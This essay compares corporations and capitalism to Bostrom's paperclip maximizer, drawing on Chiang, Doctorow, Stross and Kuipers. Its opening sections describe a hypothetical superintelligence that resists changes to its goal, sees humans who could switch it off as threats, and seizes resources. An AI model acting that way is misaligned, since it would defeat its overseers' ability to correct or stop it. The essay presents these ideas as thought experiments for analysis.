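# Corporations and capitalism as existing paperclip maximizers

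## The paperclip maximizer, the corporation and what is being compared

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which destroys everything people value in the process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and it has become a stock example of how a very capable machine could be dangerous without malice. In December 2017, two science fiction writers applied the idea to business. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) argued that the fear of such machines reflects Silicon Valley's own conduct. Charles Stross called corporations old and very slow AIs in *Dude you broke the Future*, a keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. The blog Boing Boing (2017) explained the phrase as meaning machines built to optimize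 one kind of growth above every moral consideration.

Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what is being compared. People who use it mean different things by "corporation", and some mean capitalism as a whole.

### Bostrom's thought experiment

Bostrom's 2003 paper is about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. It mentions paperclips twice, briefly. Bostrom first brings them up when discussing motives. He sees no reason to assume, as people tend to, that a clever machine would want roughly what clever people want. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its only goal, or it might have a completely arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, and it would then resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could create such a machine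 by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom's paper leaves the machine's way of choosing implicit. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a reference site about AI, spells it out: given two actions, the agent always prefers the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips. In the simplest form,

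value of an action = 1 × (expected number of paperclips) + 0 × (everything else).

"Expected" here means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of 100 million paperclips counts as 10 million and beats a certain 5 million. (The full version on Arbital also multiplies each paperclip by the number of seconds it lasts.) Suppose one plan yields a million paperclips and leaves a town standing, while another yields a million and one and levels the town. The agent takes the second plan, not out of hostility but because it gives everything except paperclips a value of zero, including the town.

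A machine that gave human welfare zero weight would still have reasons to study people closely. Bostrom (2012) remarks in a later paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. People can switch machines off, and their bodies are made of matter the machine could use.

The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal lacks the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war. People who use the term usually don't mean it literally. Arbital applies it to any AI whose goal is some distance from what humans prefer, on the grounds that pursuing such a goal hard enough would leave a world just as worthless to us. In this looser sense, profit can take the place of paperclips.

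### Goals, means and optimizers

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes it as the agent's *raison d'être*, to which it tailors everything else it does. The imagined machine's final goal is to make paperclips. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's example is filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but most people do it because not doing it causes trouble that interferes with what they care about.

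Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. A machine designed to calculate the digits of pi and one designed to count the grains of sand on a beach will both do better if they go on existing, keep their goals intact, become smarter, improve their technology and acquire resources. Giving an agent a modest goal may not do much to prevent this. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had made 32, so long as the checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued. But Bostrom adds a qualification that matters for companies, which is that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to keep expanding.

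The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could be highly intelligent. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that strange goals are likely or that designers could easily give a machine the goal they had in mind.

"Optimization process" is the loosest of these terms. It covers anything that steers the world toward outcomes that score high on some measure, whether or not it thinks. Evolution, for example, has no mind but produces organisms that are good at reproducing. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) groups evolution with capitalism, which optimizes for money, and politics, which optimizes for electability. It treats corporations and future superintelligences as two kinds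 of non-human optimizer, alike in some ways and different in many others. The term lets a writer say that a corporation resembles an AI without claiming that it has beliefs or desires.

### What a corporation is

Bostrom himself discussed corporations in the 2003 paper and concluded that they are not superintelligences. He wrote that they can perform intellectual feats no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single person. On his terms, a corporation could be a maximizer, but it would be less capable than a superintelligence and more uneven across fields.

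Its legal nature is easier to pin down. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, draw mainly on the laws of seven countries, among them Brazil, Japan and the United States, and hold that business corporations have the same five features everywhere:

- Legal personality. The corporation counts as a person in law, so that it, and not its shareholders, owns the factory, signs the contracts and goes to court.
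- Limited liability. If the corporation fails, shareholders lose what they put in, and its creditors cannot come after their houses.
- Transferable shares. A shareholder can sell out without disturbing the business.
- Delegated management. A board of directors has charge of the corporation's affairs and oversees the managers.
- Investor ownership. The people who supply the capital hold the ultimate rights of control and receive what remains after the corporation has paid everyone else.

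*Economic Analysis of Corporate Law* (Gindis and Petrin, 2020) notes that almost all large businesses are corporations. "Firm" is a broader term that also covers unincorporated businesses, such as a bakery run as a partnership. People who talk of paperclip maximizers don't have such businesses in mind.

A corporation also has no fixed lifespan. Stross quotes the eighteenth-century legal writer Stewart Kyd, who described a body with "perpetual succession under an artificial form", meaning that its members come and go while the body persists. Creating a corporation in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament until 1844, when a new law let people register a company for a fee. In practice, though, by Stross's figures, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from about 60 years in the 1950s to under 20 now, largely because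 companies buy one another.

Scholars disagree about who, if anyone, owns a corporation. In *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, Langlois (2026) describes a group who hold that shareholders own only their shares, because nobody can own a legal person. He disagrees, and thinks managers are the shareholders' agents. On either view, managers may not do what shareholders want. Economists who treat shareholders as owners call this the agency problem, and Armour and colleagues note that share trading has worsened it by encouraging the separation of ownership from control.

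### What profit maximization means

Profit is revenue minus costs. A firm maximizes profit when it chooses the action with the largest expected profit out of everything it could do. This is a much stronger condition than making a profit or preferring more profit to less when nothing else is at stake.

Writers on this subject often switch between profit and related measures. Stross speaks of maximizing revenue in one passage and return to shareholders in another. These goals can conflict even in ordinary cases. Imagined figures for a car maker show how. Each car costs $28,000 to build. At a price of $30,000 the company sells 100,000 cars, for revenue of $3 billion and a profit of $200 million. At $29,000 it sells 150,000, which raises revenue to $4.35 billion but lowers profit to $150 million. The company would cut the price if it were maximizing revenue, but not if it were maximizing profit.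 Either price might maximize shareholder value, the financial worth of the company to its owners. A share is a claim on future earnings, so investors pay far more for a company that is still growing, as a speaker in Salon (2026) points out. If the extra customers are likely to come back, the price cut could raise the value of the shares even as it lowers this year's profit.

None of these sums includes the harm to a stranger who breathes the exhaust fumes. That harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the firm's accounts. Externalities are the closest thing in business to the zero in the paperclip formula, and they give the comparison most of its force.

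Even in theory, the firm differs from the paperclip maximizer in two ways. In a 1970 article that Langlois discusses, the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers should do what the owners want, which would usually be to make as much money as possible while following society's basic rules, in both law and ethical custom. The paperclip maximizer has no such limits. A tax on fumes also makes the fumes a cost to the firm. The other difference is that a firm ordinarily gets its revenue from customers who choose to pay, so what they want has some weight in its decisions, though only as a means to profit and only if they have money. Economists disagree about whether real firms maximize profit, within limits or otherwise.

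### A firm, an industry or the whole market

"Corporation" can mean several things in this comparison, the narrowest being a single firm, such as one car maker. Mishra uses this meaning in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, which treats the corporation as a decision-making system whose single objective is profit. Stross also starts with a single firm, describing Tesla as a battery maximizer whose underlying design is to maximize the return to shareholders. A single firm can fairly plausibly be said to have a goal, because its board can adopt one, its accounts measure progress toward it, and its managers can lose their jobs for missing it.

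A corporation's board can vote for a different goal next year, but a paperclip maximizer would never do this. Bostrom argues that an agent will avoid changing its goal because the change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. He limited this argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal. He doubted that humans always have one, and it is at least as doubtful that firms do.

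Some economists would deny that a firm has a goal at all. Friedman held that only people can have goals. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who built on his work in 1976, described the firm as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among workers, suppliers, investors and customers. Langlois points out that on this view it makes no sense to ask what the corporation is for. Mishra admits that talk of what corporations want is metaphor, but defends it by arguing that we have no better language for complex systems that make decisions.

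Stross says the car industry is not a pure paperclip maximizer by itself and has to be considered together with oil, road construction, accident insurance and the lobbyists who win favourable laws. Together, he says, they form a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem", and he counts about one and a quarter million road deaths a year among its side effects. No board runs this ecosystem, so it can be said to have a goal only to the extent that its members' interests overlap. Car makers and oil companies, for example, both gain when a city builds motorways and neglects its trams, and both can pay lobbyists to press for that. But their interests overlap only partly. When a driver switches to an electric car, a car maker gains a sale and an oil company loses a customer. The industry can push hard in one direction for decades without anyone having chosen that direction, and its members can stop acting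 together when their interests diverge.

The broadest version of the comparison is about competition among all firms. Midway through his essay, Chiang shifts from corporations to the capitalism that shapes the people who run them. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* locates the danger in financial systems that work as intended and pursue short-term shareholder value. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* imagines that such a process might end in an enormously efficient but pointless economy that gathers resources in order to gather more.

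A market has the weakest claim of all to having a goal, since nobody sets one for it. Its apparent goal comes from selection. Car makers that cannot cover their costs eventually close, so the survivors are the ones that did cover them, whatever their managers were trying to do. This makes the market an optimization process in roughly the sense that evolution is one, but it is hard to say what it optimizes. It can hardly be total profit, because competition for profit can reduce the total. When two car makers keep undercutting each other, both can end up earning less than if neither had started.

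Evidence about one of these levels does not necessarily apply to another. A memo in which directors knowingly accept a deadly defect is evidence about a firm, but perhaps not much about markets. Proof that markets weed out unprofitable firms would not show that any director aims at the highest possible profit. The remedies also differ. Shareholders can replace a firm's board, but the car and oil industries have no common board to replace, and changing what a market rewards generally takes a law.

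### The questions in dispute

The writers on this subject divide over the following:

- Do firms maximize anything, or do owners, managers, workers and customers pull them in too many directions for the word to fit?
- What has kept corporations from doing to the world what the paperclip maximizer does to it, and would the same restraints hold against a machine far more capable than any firm?
- Does the likeness count against the fear of AI? Chiang's charge is one of projection, the attribution of one's own unacknowledged traits to someone or something else. A person could accept that diagnosis of Silicon Valley and still ask whether the machines would be dangerous.
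- If companies in pursuit of profit are the ones building advanced AI, how much of the danger lies in the companies and how much in what they build?
- Does the comparison help people to understand the risk from artificial agents, or does it give them a reason to talk about something more familiar?

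## Ted Chiang's claim that fear of AI reflects Silicon Valley's own conduct

Before Chiang, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow had also suggested that people who fear AI are really afraid of something else. He concluded in *Skynet Ascendant*, a column in the July 2015 issue of the magazine *Locus*, that they are afraid of corporations.

### Doctorow's column of 2015

Doctorow starts from the view that science fiction is terrible at predicting the future and great at predicting the present. Writers imagine every sort of future, and editors, booksellers and readers determine which ones succeed. The successes show what many people already hope for or dread. He recommends paying most attention to the impossible parts, such as the machines in *The Matrix* that use humans as batteries, because something in them must resonate with people's experience.

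Doctorow applies this idea to two earlier periods. After the Second World War, when economic growth was reaching the middle class and governments were building motorways, popular science fiction was full of vast public works such as cities in orbit. By the 1980s the rich had regained much of their political influence (Doctorow takes this history from the economist Thomas Piketty), and that decade's cyberpunk novels put skilled workers in a semi-disposable underclass while the very rich lived in orbiting hotels. He chooses the murderous AI as the example for his own time. Audiences still knew Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in *The Terminator*, about thirty years after the film's release.

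Doctorow thought this fear was far out of proportion to what AI could do in 2015. Google's self-driving cars needed roads that people had mapped by hand, and ad-targeting systems kept choosing the wrong ads. He thought corporations were a better object for the fear, and describes them as autonomous, transnational and spread throughout the physical world and the economy. He says they run on a kind of code, made up of accounting practices and financial regulation. In his account, this code forbids managers to treat people with empathy because the law obliges them to side with investors against workers and customers, though many lawyers reject this reading of the law.

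He compares people to the bacteria in a human gut. A corporation needs people to survive, but any one of them is replaceable, and it is neither hostile nor sympathetic to them. When some of them attack it, it fights them off without emotion, as a patient fights an infection with antibiotics. Similarly, the paperclip maximizer would destroy a town without disliking anyone in it. But the comparison also implies a limit that doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, which could do without people altogether. Someone who killed off all their gut bacteria would fall ill, and a corporation with no workers or customers would have no revenue.

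The weak point of Doctorow's theory is that it doesn't help anyone choose between competing readings. One reader commented under the column that zombies were much more relevant to people than futuristic AI and might express a fear of rebellious masses from outside, which is about as plausible as Doctorow's reading. His remarks about the feeble AI of 2015 also don't answer the warnings of two people he mentions, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who were worried about machines that did not exist yet.

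### Chiang's essay of 2017

Chiang published his essay on 18 December 2017, in a BuzzFeed series about the forces that had shaped people's lives that year. He writes about the fears of the people who run corporations, whereas Doctorow had written about the fears of ordinary readers and filmgoers, who are affected by what corporations do. Chiang's claim is more surprising because it requires powerful people to be frightened by something that resembles them.

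Chiang uses the example of a strawberry-picking AI and never mentions paperclips. Musk had described this AI to the journalist Maureen Dowd for a *Vanity Fair* article that April. Its job looks harmless, but it keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, and it might eventually destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields to get the most strawberries. That summer, Musk also told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilization. Chiang says most people find the strawberry story absurd, and he asks why so many technologists don't.

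Chiang answers that they are used to technology companies, which behave this way. He says every start-up wants to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, with little thought for the consequences. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things". When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Uber described this as disrupting the car loan industry, but Chiang says everyone else saw it as predatory lending. He jokes that a strawberry machine pitching to an investor would call its plan disruption too.

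Chiang argues that this likeness is not an accident, because superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could have imagined it as almost anything. They could have pictured a kindly genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to follow. Nothing in the idea itself favours a ruthless monopolist, so he concludes that this picture must reflect the people who imagined it.

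Bostrom's earlier argument about instrumental convergence applies to Chiang's mathematician as well as to the strawberry picker. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, more electricity and nobody around to switch it off, so it is not obviously safer. To make his point, Chiang would have to show that this reasoning about instrumental goals fails, and he doesn't discuss it.

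The most original part of Chiang's essay is about insight. Psychologists use the word for a person's recognition of their own condition, such as knowing that they have a mental illness. Chiang says it more broadly means the ability to recognize patterns in one's own behaviour, which makes it a kind of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. He believes that most humans have this ability and that animals don't. He thinks the best test of whether an AI had reached human-level cognition would be whether it showed insight.

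Musk's machine would fail that test. It can solve problems that no human can, yet it never stops to ask whether its current course is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done at some point. Chiang says he found this combination odd until he realized that machines without insight were already all around us and that "we just call them corporations".

Chiang grants that the people who run corporations are presumably capable of insight, but he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He says it wears that capacity away over time by requiring them to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. For example, an executive at a social media company might suspect that a popular feature is making teenagers miserable. Removing it would cost the company advertising revenue, and the executive would have to defend that loss to colleagues whose bonuses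 depend on the revenue. Nobody would have to defend keeping the feature, so the company keeps it despite the executive's suspicion.

The example also shows that Chiang conflates the ability to notice what one is doing with the ability to change course as a result. A company whose executives notice what it is doing may still be unable to change course, and the orthogonality thesis implies that the same could be true of a machine, however intelligent it was.

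Chiang says people expect governments to oversee corporations because corporations lack insight, but the internet has almost no regulation. He traces this to John Perry Barlow's 1996 manifesto, which declared that governments had no jurisdiction over cyberspace. People in technology went on to treat that idea as an axiom. Chiang finds the same lack of outside control in stories of AI disaster. He says anyone who objects that humans would never give an AI so much freedom will be told that they have misunderstood and that an off switch wouldn't apply. In his view, the imagined AI behaves like a Silicon Valley libertarian, acting without permission unless someone can stop it.

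Legislators could have regulated internet companies and mostly chose not to, whereas the people who fear superintelligence think we might be unable to control it even if everyone tried. Chiang does not address this difference.

Some people who fear AI propose making it "friendly", with goals aligned to human ones. Chiang finds this ironic, given that society never managed to teach corporations ethics and did nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He suspects that people enjoy thinking about the AI problem more, much as they would rather imagine a zombie apocalypse than work out how to limit global warming. His own worry in 2017 was the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. They had escaped antitrust scrutiny because they didn't raise prices for consumers, although it had become almost impossible to run a business online without Google's services. The irony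 he points out is fair, but it doesn't particularly support his side, since someone who fears AI could take the failure to align Facebook's goals as a reason to be more afraid.

Chiang doubts that technology companies stir up fear of superintelligence to distract people from what they do with their users' data. If they did, he would expect the loudest warnings to come from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang concludes that the people issuing the warnings are probably sincere.

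Chiang thinks the warnings reflect technologists' inability to conceive of moderation as a virtue. He argues that Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, assume a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business. Slate Star Codex observes that this is an argument from projection, although Chiang doesn't use the word. He writes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He connects this with a saying that the critic Fredric Jameson made popular, that people can picture the world ending more easily than they can picture capitalism ending. He adds that Silicon Valley's capitalists imagine unchecked capitalism ending the world.

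Chiang ends by comparing companies to people who get carried away in pursuit of a goal and need a friend or a therapist to point it out. He wants companies to respond to a similar wake-up call and recognize that gaining market share is no excuse for ignoring everything else. He says he is not asking them to abandon capitalism completely, only to practise it differently. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), a report on the essay published two days later, credits him with asking whether predatory capitalism will finally destroy life on Earth. This is more apocalyptic than what he wrote. He was explaining why certain people imagine the end of the world as they do, and did not predict that it would end.

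Chiang's appeal fits awkwardly with his earlier argument. If capitalism doesn't reward executives for using their judgment, a company whose executives do use it may lose ground to one whose executives don't. Regulation would deal with his complaint more directly, and he does chide people for finding it dull, but he addresses his closing paragraph to companies, not legislators.

### Why people hold the fear, and whether it is justified

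Chiang claims that technologists fear AI because they see their own conduct in it. This psychological claim can be true or false independently of his claims about AI, a point that Slate Star Codex pressed against him. A man who has cheated all his business partners may suspect the next one because of his own record, and that partner may still be a cheat. Chiang correctly writes that the doomsayers' sincerity doesn't show that the threat is real, but the threat could be real even if their fear comes from projection.

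Zuckerberg's calm about AI counts against Chiang's psychological claim that ruthless founders project their ruthlessness onto machines. Chiang's evidence for the claim is that the imagined machine resembles technology companies, and that Musk and Gates made their fortunes in such companies. But Zuckerberg did too, and Chiang quotes his company's motto when he calls start-up culture a possible blueprint for civilization-destroying AIs. If Chiang were right about projection, Zuckerberg ought to have been among the most frightened. Chiang uses Zuckerberg's calm to rule out the idea that the fear is a ploy, but doesn't mention that it also counts against projection. He could reply that not everyone projects, but he would then need a way to tell who does without relying on who is afraid.

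The origin of the paperclip story also doesn't quite fit Chiang's explanation. Bostrom, a philosopher rather than a tech founder, published it in 2003, the year before Facebook was founded. Projection might still explain why the idea later caught on in Silicon Valley, but that is a smaller claim than the one in Chiang's essay.

Chiang says much less about AI itself. He thinks the notion of superintelligence is vague, and he suggests that a superintelligent machine ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. This would be his strongest point if it were true, because a machine clever enough to take over the world would then be too sensible to do it for the sake of strawberries, but he doesn't argue for it. He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that had become the best Go player in the world within days by playing against itself.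 It didn't make him worry about a superintelligence, partly because its techniques were no use for physical tasks, and a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. That was a judgment about one program in 2017, and it has little bearing on later machines built in other ways.

### What Chiang has said since

He supplied some of the missing argument in a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (listed in Locus' *Blinks*, 2021). The essay argues against the intelligence explosion, the idea that programs might design better versions of themselves, which would design better ones again, and so on without end. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, a report from the University of Notre Dame, quotes his conclusion that the idea becomes less plausible the more we examine its implicit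 assumptions. This applies directly to Musk's strawberry picker, which becomes dangerous by redesigning itself. The argument is about machines and not the people who fear them, so its soundness doesn't depend on Silicon Valley's motives. It leaves open whether human engineers could build a dangerously capable machine through successive improvements.

The other item was an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. According to Olsen, Chiang told Klein that fears about technology are best understood as fears about capitalism. The 2017 essay made a similar claim, but about billionaires who saw their own conduct in AI. In the interview, Chiang is describing people in general, who worry about what companies will do to them with technology, and this brings him closer to Doctorow.

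The newer version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on projection. A warehouse worker who fears being replaced by a robot is afraid of a decision her employer would make. She might welcome the same robot if it meant shorter hours at the same pay, so her fear is about capitalism. But this version doesn't explain the fear of a machine that escapes everyone's control, which is the fear Chiang set out to explain in 2017.

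In 2023 Chiang changed the comparison in another *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" The title refers to McKinsey & Company, a consulting firm that executives pay for advice on running their businesses. Pennington (2023), a journalist, summarizes Chiang as proposing that we stop treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons and think of it as a management consultancy, faceless and beholden to capital. Pennington finds this partly reassuring, since people can control such a thing, but he is scared that the control would rest with Musk, Zuckerberg and the heads of the other large technology companies.

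Chiang's comparison of AI to a consultancy differs from his earlier comparison of the strawberry machine to corporations, even though a consultancy is itself a corporation. The strawberry machine and the corporations had goals of their own, whereas a consultancy works toward its client's goals. If it recommends laying off a thousand people, it does so because the client wants lower costs, so the client's aims explain the recommendation. In this comparison, AI is a tool that adds to the power of whoever pays for it, and the company that uses it is still something like a paperclip maximizer.

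Chiang's view of where change might come from has also shifted. In *Technological Futures* (2024), a conversation with the artist Agnieszka Kurant, he said that AI is capitalism's attempt to find the perfect worker, and that the attempt will probably fail. Capitalism will need human workers for the foreseeable future, and he thinks they will inevitably fight for their rights. He pointed to the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions, which had recently won limits on generative AI (software that produces text, images or video) from the studios. This avoids the problem with the wake-up call, because a union can force a company to change without waiting for it to develop insight.

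Chiang also returned to Jameson's line about the end of capitalism, and this time he answered it. The novelist Ursula Le Guin had remarked that the power of capitalism seems inescapable, but so did the divine right of kings. For much of history, he said, people would have found it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of that right, yet it ended. He was not calling for capitalism to end, but he didn't repeat his 2017 assurance that companies could keep it.

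By 2026 he was speaking more harshly about the companies' motives. In *The science, the fiction, the thought*, a Gamereactor interview at the Celsius 232 festival in Spain, he said the question in science fiction used to be whether people should hand their decisions over to a machine, with legitimate arguments on both sides. Today, he said, the question is more like whether to hand them over to Amazon, and he thinks the answer is clearly no. He called generative AI "basically a tool of corporate power". He said companies benefit when people wonder whether the software thinks, and perhaps thinks better than humans do, and he called such talk "just a smokescreen" for increasing corporate power over individuals.

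In 2017 Chiang rejected a similar accusation, that warnings about AI were a ploy. Those warnings were that AI would destroy civilization, whereas the talk he criticizes in 2026 suggests that a company's product can think. An executive could be sincere about the first and calculating about the second, so Chiang hasn't simply reversed himself. Still, his earlier essay described these people as deceiving themselves, and he now says they are deceiving others. The only evidence he offers in the interview is that the deception would be useful to them. He was more careful in 2017, when he checked the ploy theory against who was actually giving the warnings and found that it didn't fit.

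Chiang returned to the theme in October 2026 with the novelist charliejane, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. She asked him about a passage in a 2024 essay by Ali Alkhatib that describes AI as an ideological project to move authority away from individuals and toward centralized power. Chiang found this description useful. Promoters of AI like to say that it is just a tool, like a hammer, and also that it will transform the world as hammers don't. Referring to his McKinsey essay, he said that it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it could help labour against capital.

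Chiang has consistently had a low opinion of AI. In 2017 he argued that Musk's strawberry picker lacked insight. In the 2024 conversation he suspected that actual intelligence requires consciousness, and with it the ability to suffer. He also expected large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, to be a dead end unless someone could stop them from degrading when they train on their own output. Developers have kept improving them since. At the festival in 2026 he said flatly that generative AI is not a thinking machine.

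Chiang's later position, unlike his 2017 essay, depends on the machines being mere instruments. The essay's claim that Silicon Valley was projecting its own conduct onto AI could be true whether or not machines could ever pursue goals of their own. But relying on AI amounts to relying on Amazon only as long as the software does what Amazon wants. A program can pursue a goal its owner never intended without having consciousness or insight, as the strawberry picker does in Musk's story.

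## Charles Stross's claim that corporations are old, slow AI

Chiang came to see AI as a tool that companies use, but Charles Stross sees the company itself as an AI, an artificial thing with goals that nobody inside it need share. His best-known statement of this idea is his Leipzig keynote of December 2017, but he had been writing about companies as inhuman creatures since 2010. The idea that an organization is a machine built out of people is older than the term "artificial intelligence".

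### Earlier versions of the idea

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that people who hand their decisions to these machines, or to machines of metal, will not get the right answers unless they ask the right questions. He also recalled the fairy tales in which someone with three wishes has to be very careful what to wish for. Wiener worried about people asking for the wrong thing, while Stross worries that the machine may have aims that nobody asked for.

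In "Invaders from Mars", a December 2010 blog post reprinted in *Corperate Sociopathy and Utopia* (2010), Stross asked why voters felt so powerless and offered an "admittedly whimsical" hypothesis about corporations. American courts had started to treat corporations as people in the nineteenth century, and after 1945 the United States spread its corporate model around the world. He described corporations as hive organisms whose members come and go, and put the hive's goals before their own while they belong to it. The hive pursues growth, profitability and the avoidance of pain, which for a company means lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in shareholder value.

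In his account, politicians can do little about this because companies lobby over international trade treaties, which then limit what any national government can do. Companies can also leave, and Ireland left its corporation tax unchanged during a brutal austerity budget for fear that multinationals would move elsewhere. Stross concluded that people were living "in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

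The economist Paul Krugman thought Stross had the wrong culprit. In a reply quoted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us Charlie Stross on the corporate invasion* (2010), Krugman argued that greedy individuals had caused the financial crisis by using companies such as Lehman Brothers and AIG to enrich themselves, often bringing the companies down in the process. This is a severe form of the agency problem, and it counts against the view of a company as an organism whose parts serve the whole, since a hive that avoided pain would be unlikely to let its managers ruin it. One reader commenting at Futurismic suggested that both men could be right, because the structure of a company makes most employees go along with what their bosses want, which gives cover to those enriching themselves.

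Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, liked Stross's argument but thought it was really about capitalism. Marx had described a cycle in which capitalists buy goods, sell them for more money, and reinvest the larger sum, with no natural stopping point. He had also called capital an alien power that dominates the workers who produce it. Frase argued that because people made this power themselves, the right science fiction story was a robot takeover, not an invasion from space. Stross's 2017 talk makes the same switch from alien invaders to machines.

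In the meantime, Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, had made the comparison in the terms of his own field. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), he uses a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He argues that corporations qualify, as do governments, churches and unions. A company stores some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in its employees' heads. It draws conclusions through business procedures, or when the appropriate people check someone's proposal against the company's goals.

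Kuipers argues that a large company is a separate agent from the people in it, citing Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers accepts that this can be described as Jobs losing a fight with other executives, but says the fight was also how the company made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain decides.

Kuipers also explains where a company's drives come from, which Stross's post had not done. Companies that fail to guard their wealth tend to die out, so the survivors behave as though they wanted to survive. A robot may have no such drive, because people design it. He reads even shareholder value in this light, as the assets and power of the company itself, which would be in danger if its owners all decided to cash out. (Selling shares to another investor doesn't take money out of a company, though a falling price makes it harder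 to raise more.)

He was more hopeful than Stross. As he read American law, directors may consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest, so nothing compels a company to put profit above everything. Because a company has no conscience of its own, he hoped for some way to make companies draw on their employees' moral sense. He judged the risk of a robot takeover to be very small, but he worried about a future corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. Such a company would have no employees whose moral sense it could draw on.

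### Artificial intelligence since 1553

Stross had earlier described corporations as aliens, but by 2017 he was describing them as machines. He told his audience that the most glaring novelty of the past few centuries was artificial intelligence, and he dated its arrival to somewhere between 1553 and 1844. The later date is when Britain passed its law on registering companies. He doesn't explain the earlier one, but in 1553 London merchants pooled their money for the voyage that led to the Muscovy Company, one of the first joint-stock companies.

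Stross reused his 2010 post's comparison of a corporation to a hive, whose human parts are as replaceable as the cells in a body. He argued that a company will to some extent serve its chief executive's personal desires, but can also remove him if he damages it. His example was the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had fired him a couple of months earlier.

Stross thought that Elon Musk, who feared the paperclip maximizer, already owned several. Tesla maximized batteries, SpaceX maximized payloads in orbit, and Solar City maximized solar panels. Stross said all three were ultimately designed to maximize the return to shareholders, even if this meant overheating the planet the shareholders lived on. That is an odd charge to bring against makers of electric cars and solar panels, and he offered no evidence for it. His general claim doesn't depend on Musk, though. He said that all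 companies, whether they make cars or beer or sell life insurance, share an implicit paperclip goal, which is to generate revenue. Those that fail at it go bust or are absorbed by a bigger company.

### The car industry and its regulators

Stross's longest example is the car and the industries around it. Cars need filling stations and pipelines, which need access to land with oil under it. He argues that this need led to foreign troops being stationed permanently in Iraq and to a dependent dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. In the countries where people drive them, cars bring laws on jaywalking and drink-driving. They also encourage planners to lay out suburbs at a scale that suits drivers, which is bad for buses and trams because they work best where people live close together.

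Companies pay lobbyists to get laws that suit them and, Stross adds, pay bribes when they can get away with it. His subtler example is Ernest Marples, the British transport minister behind the 1960s railway reforms that closed many branch lines. Marples made a considerable fortune in those years from shares in a company that built motorways.

Stross took his figure of 1.25 million road deaths a year from the World Health Organization, which has since put the number for 2021 at about 1.19 million. He says the toll rivals the First World War. Roughly ten million soldiers died in that war, about as many people as die on the roads in eight years.

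It is harder to say how many of these deaths to blame on companies. When a car kills a pedestrian, the death is clearly an externality. But many of the dead are drivers, and a car maker has some commercial reason to keep its customers alive. People would also die on the roads if the state made all the cars. Lobbying can account only for the deaths that safer laws or better trams would have prevented, and Stross doesn't estimate how many there are.

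He grants that cars have become much safer, and he credits the law. Indicators and four-wheel brakes were optional in the 1930s, and seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s. He sees regulatory agencies as the chosen tool for stopping paperclip maximizers from getting out of control, but thinks they often fail through capture or delay.

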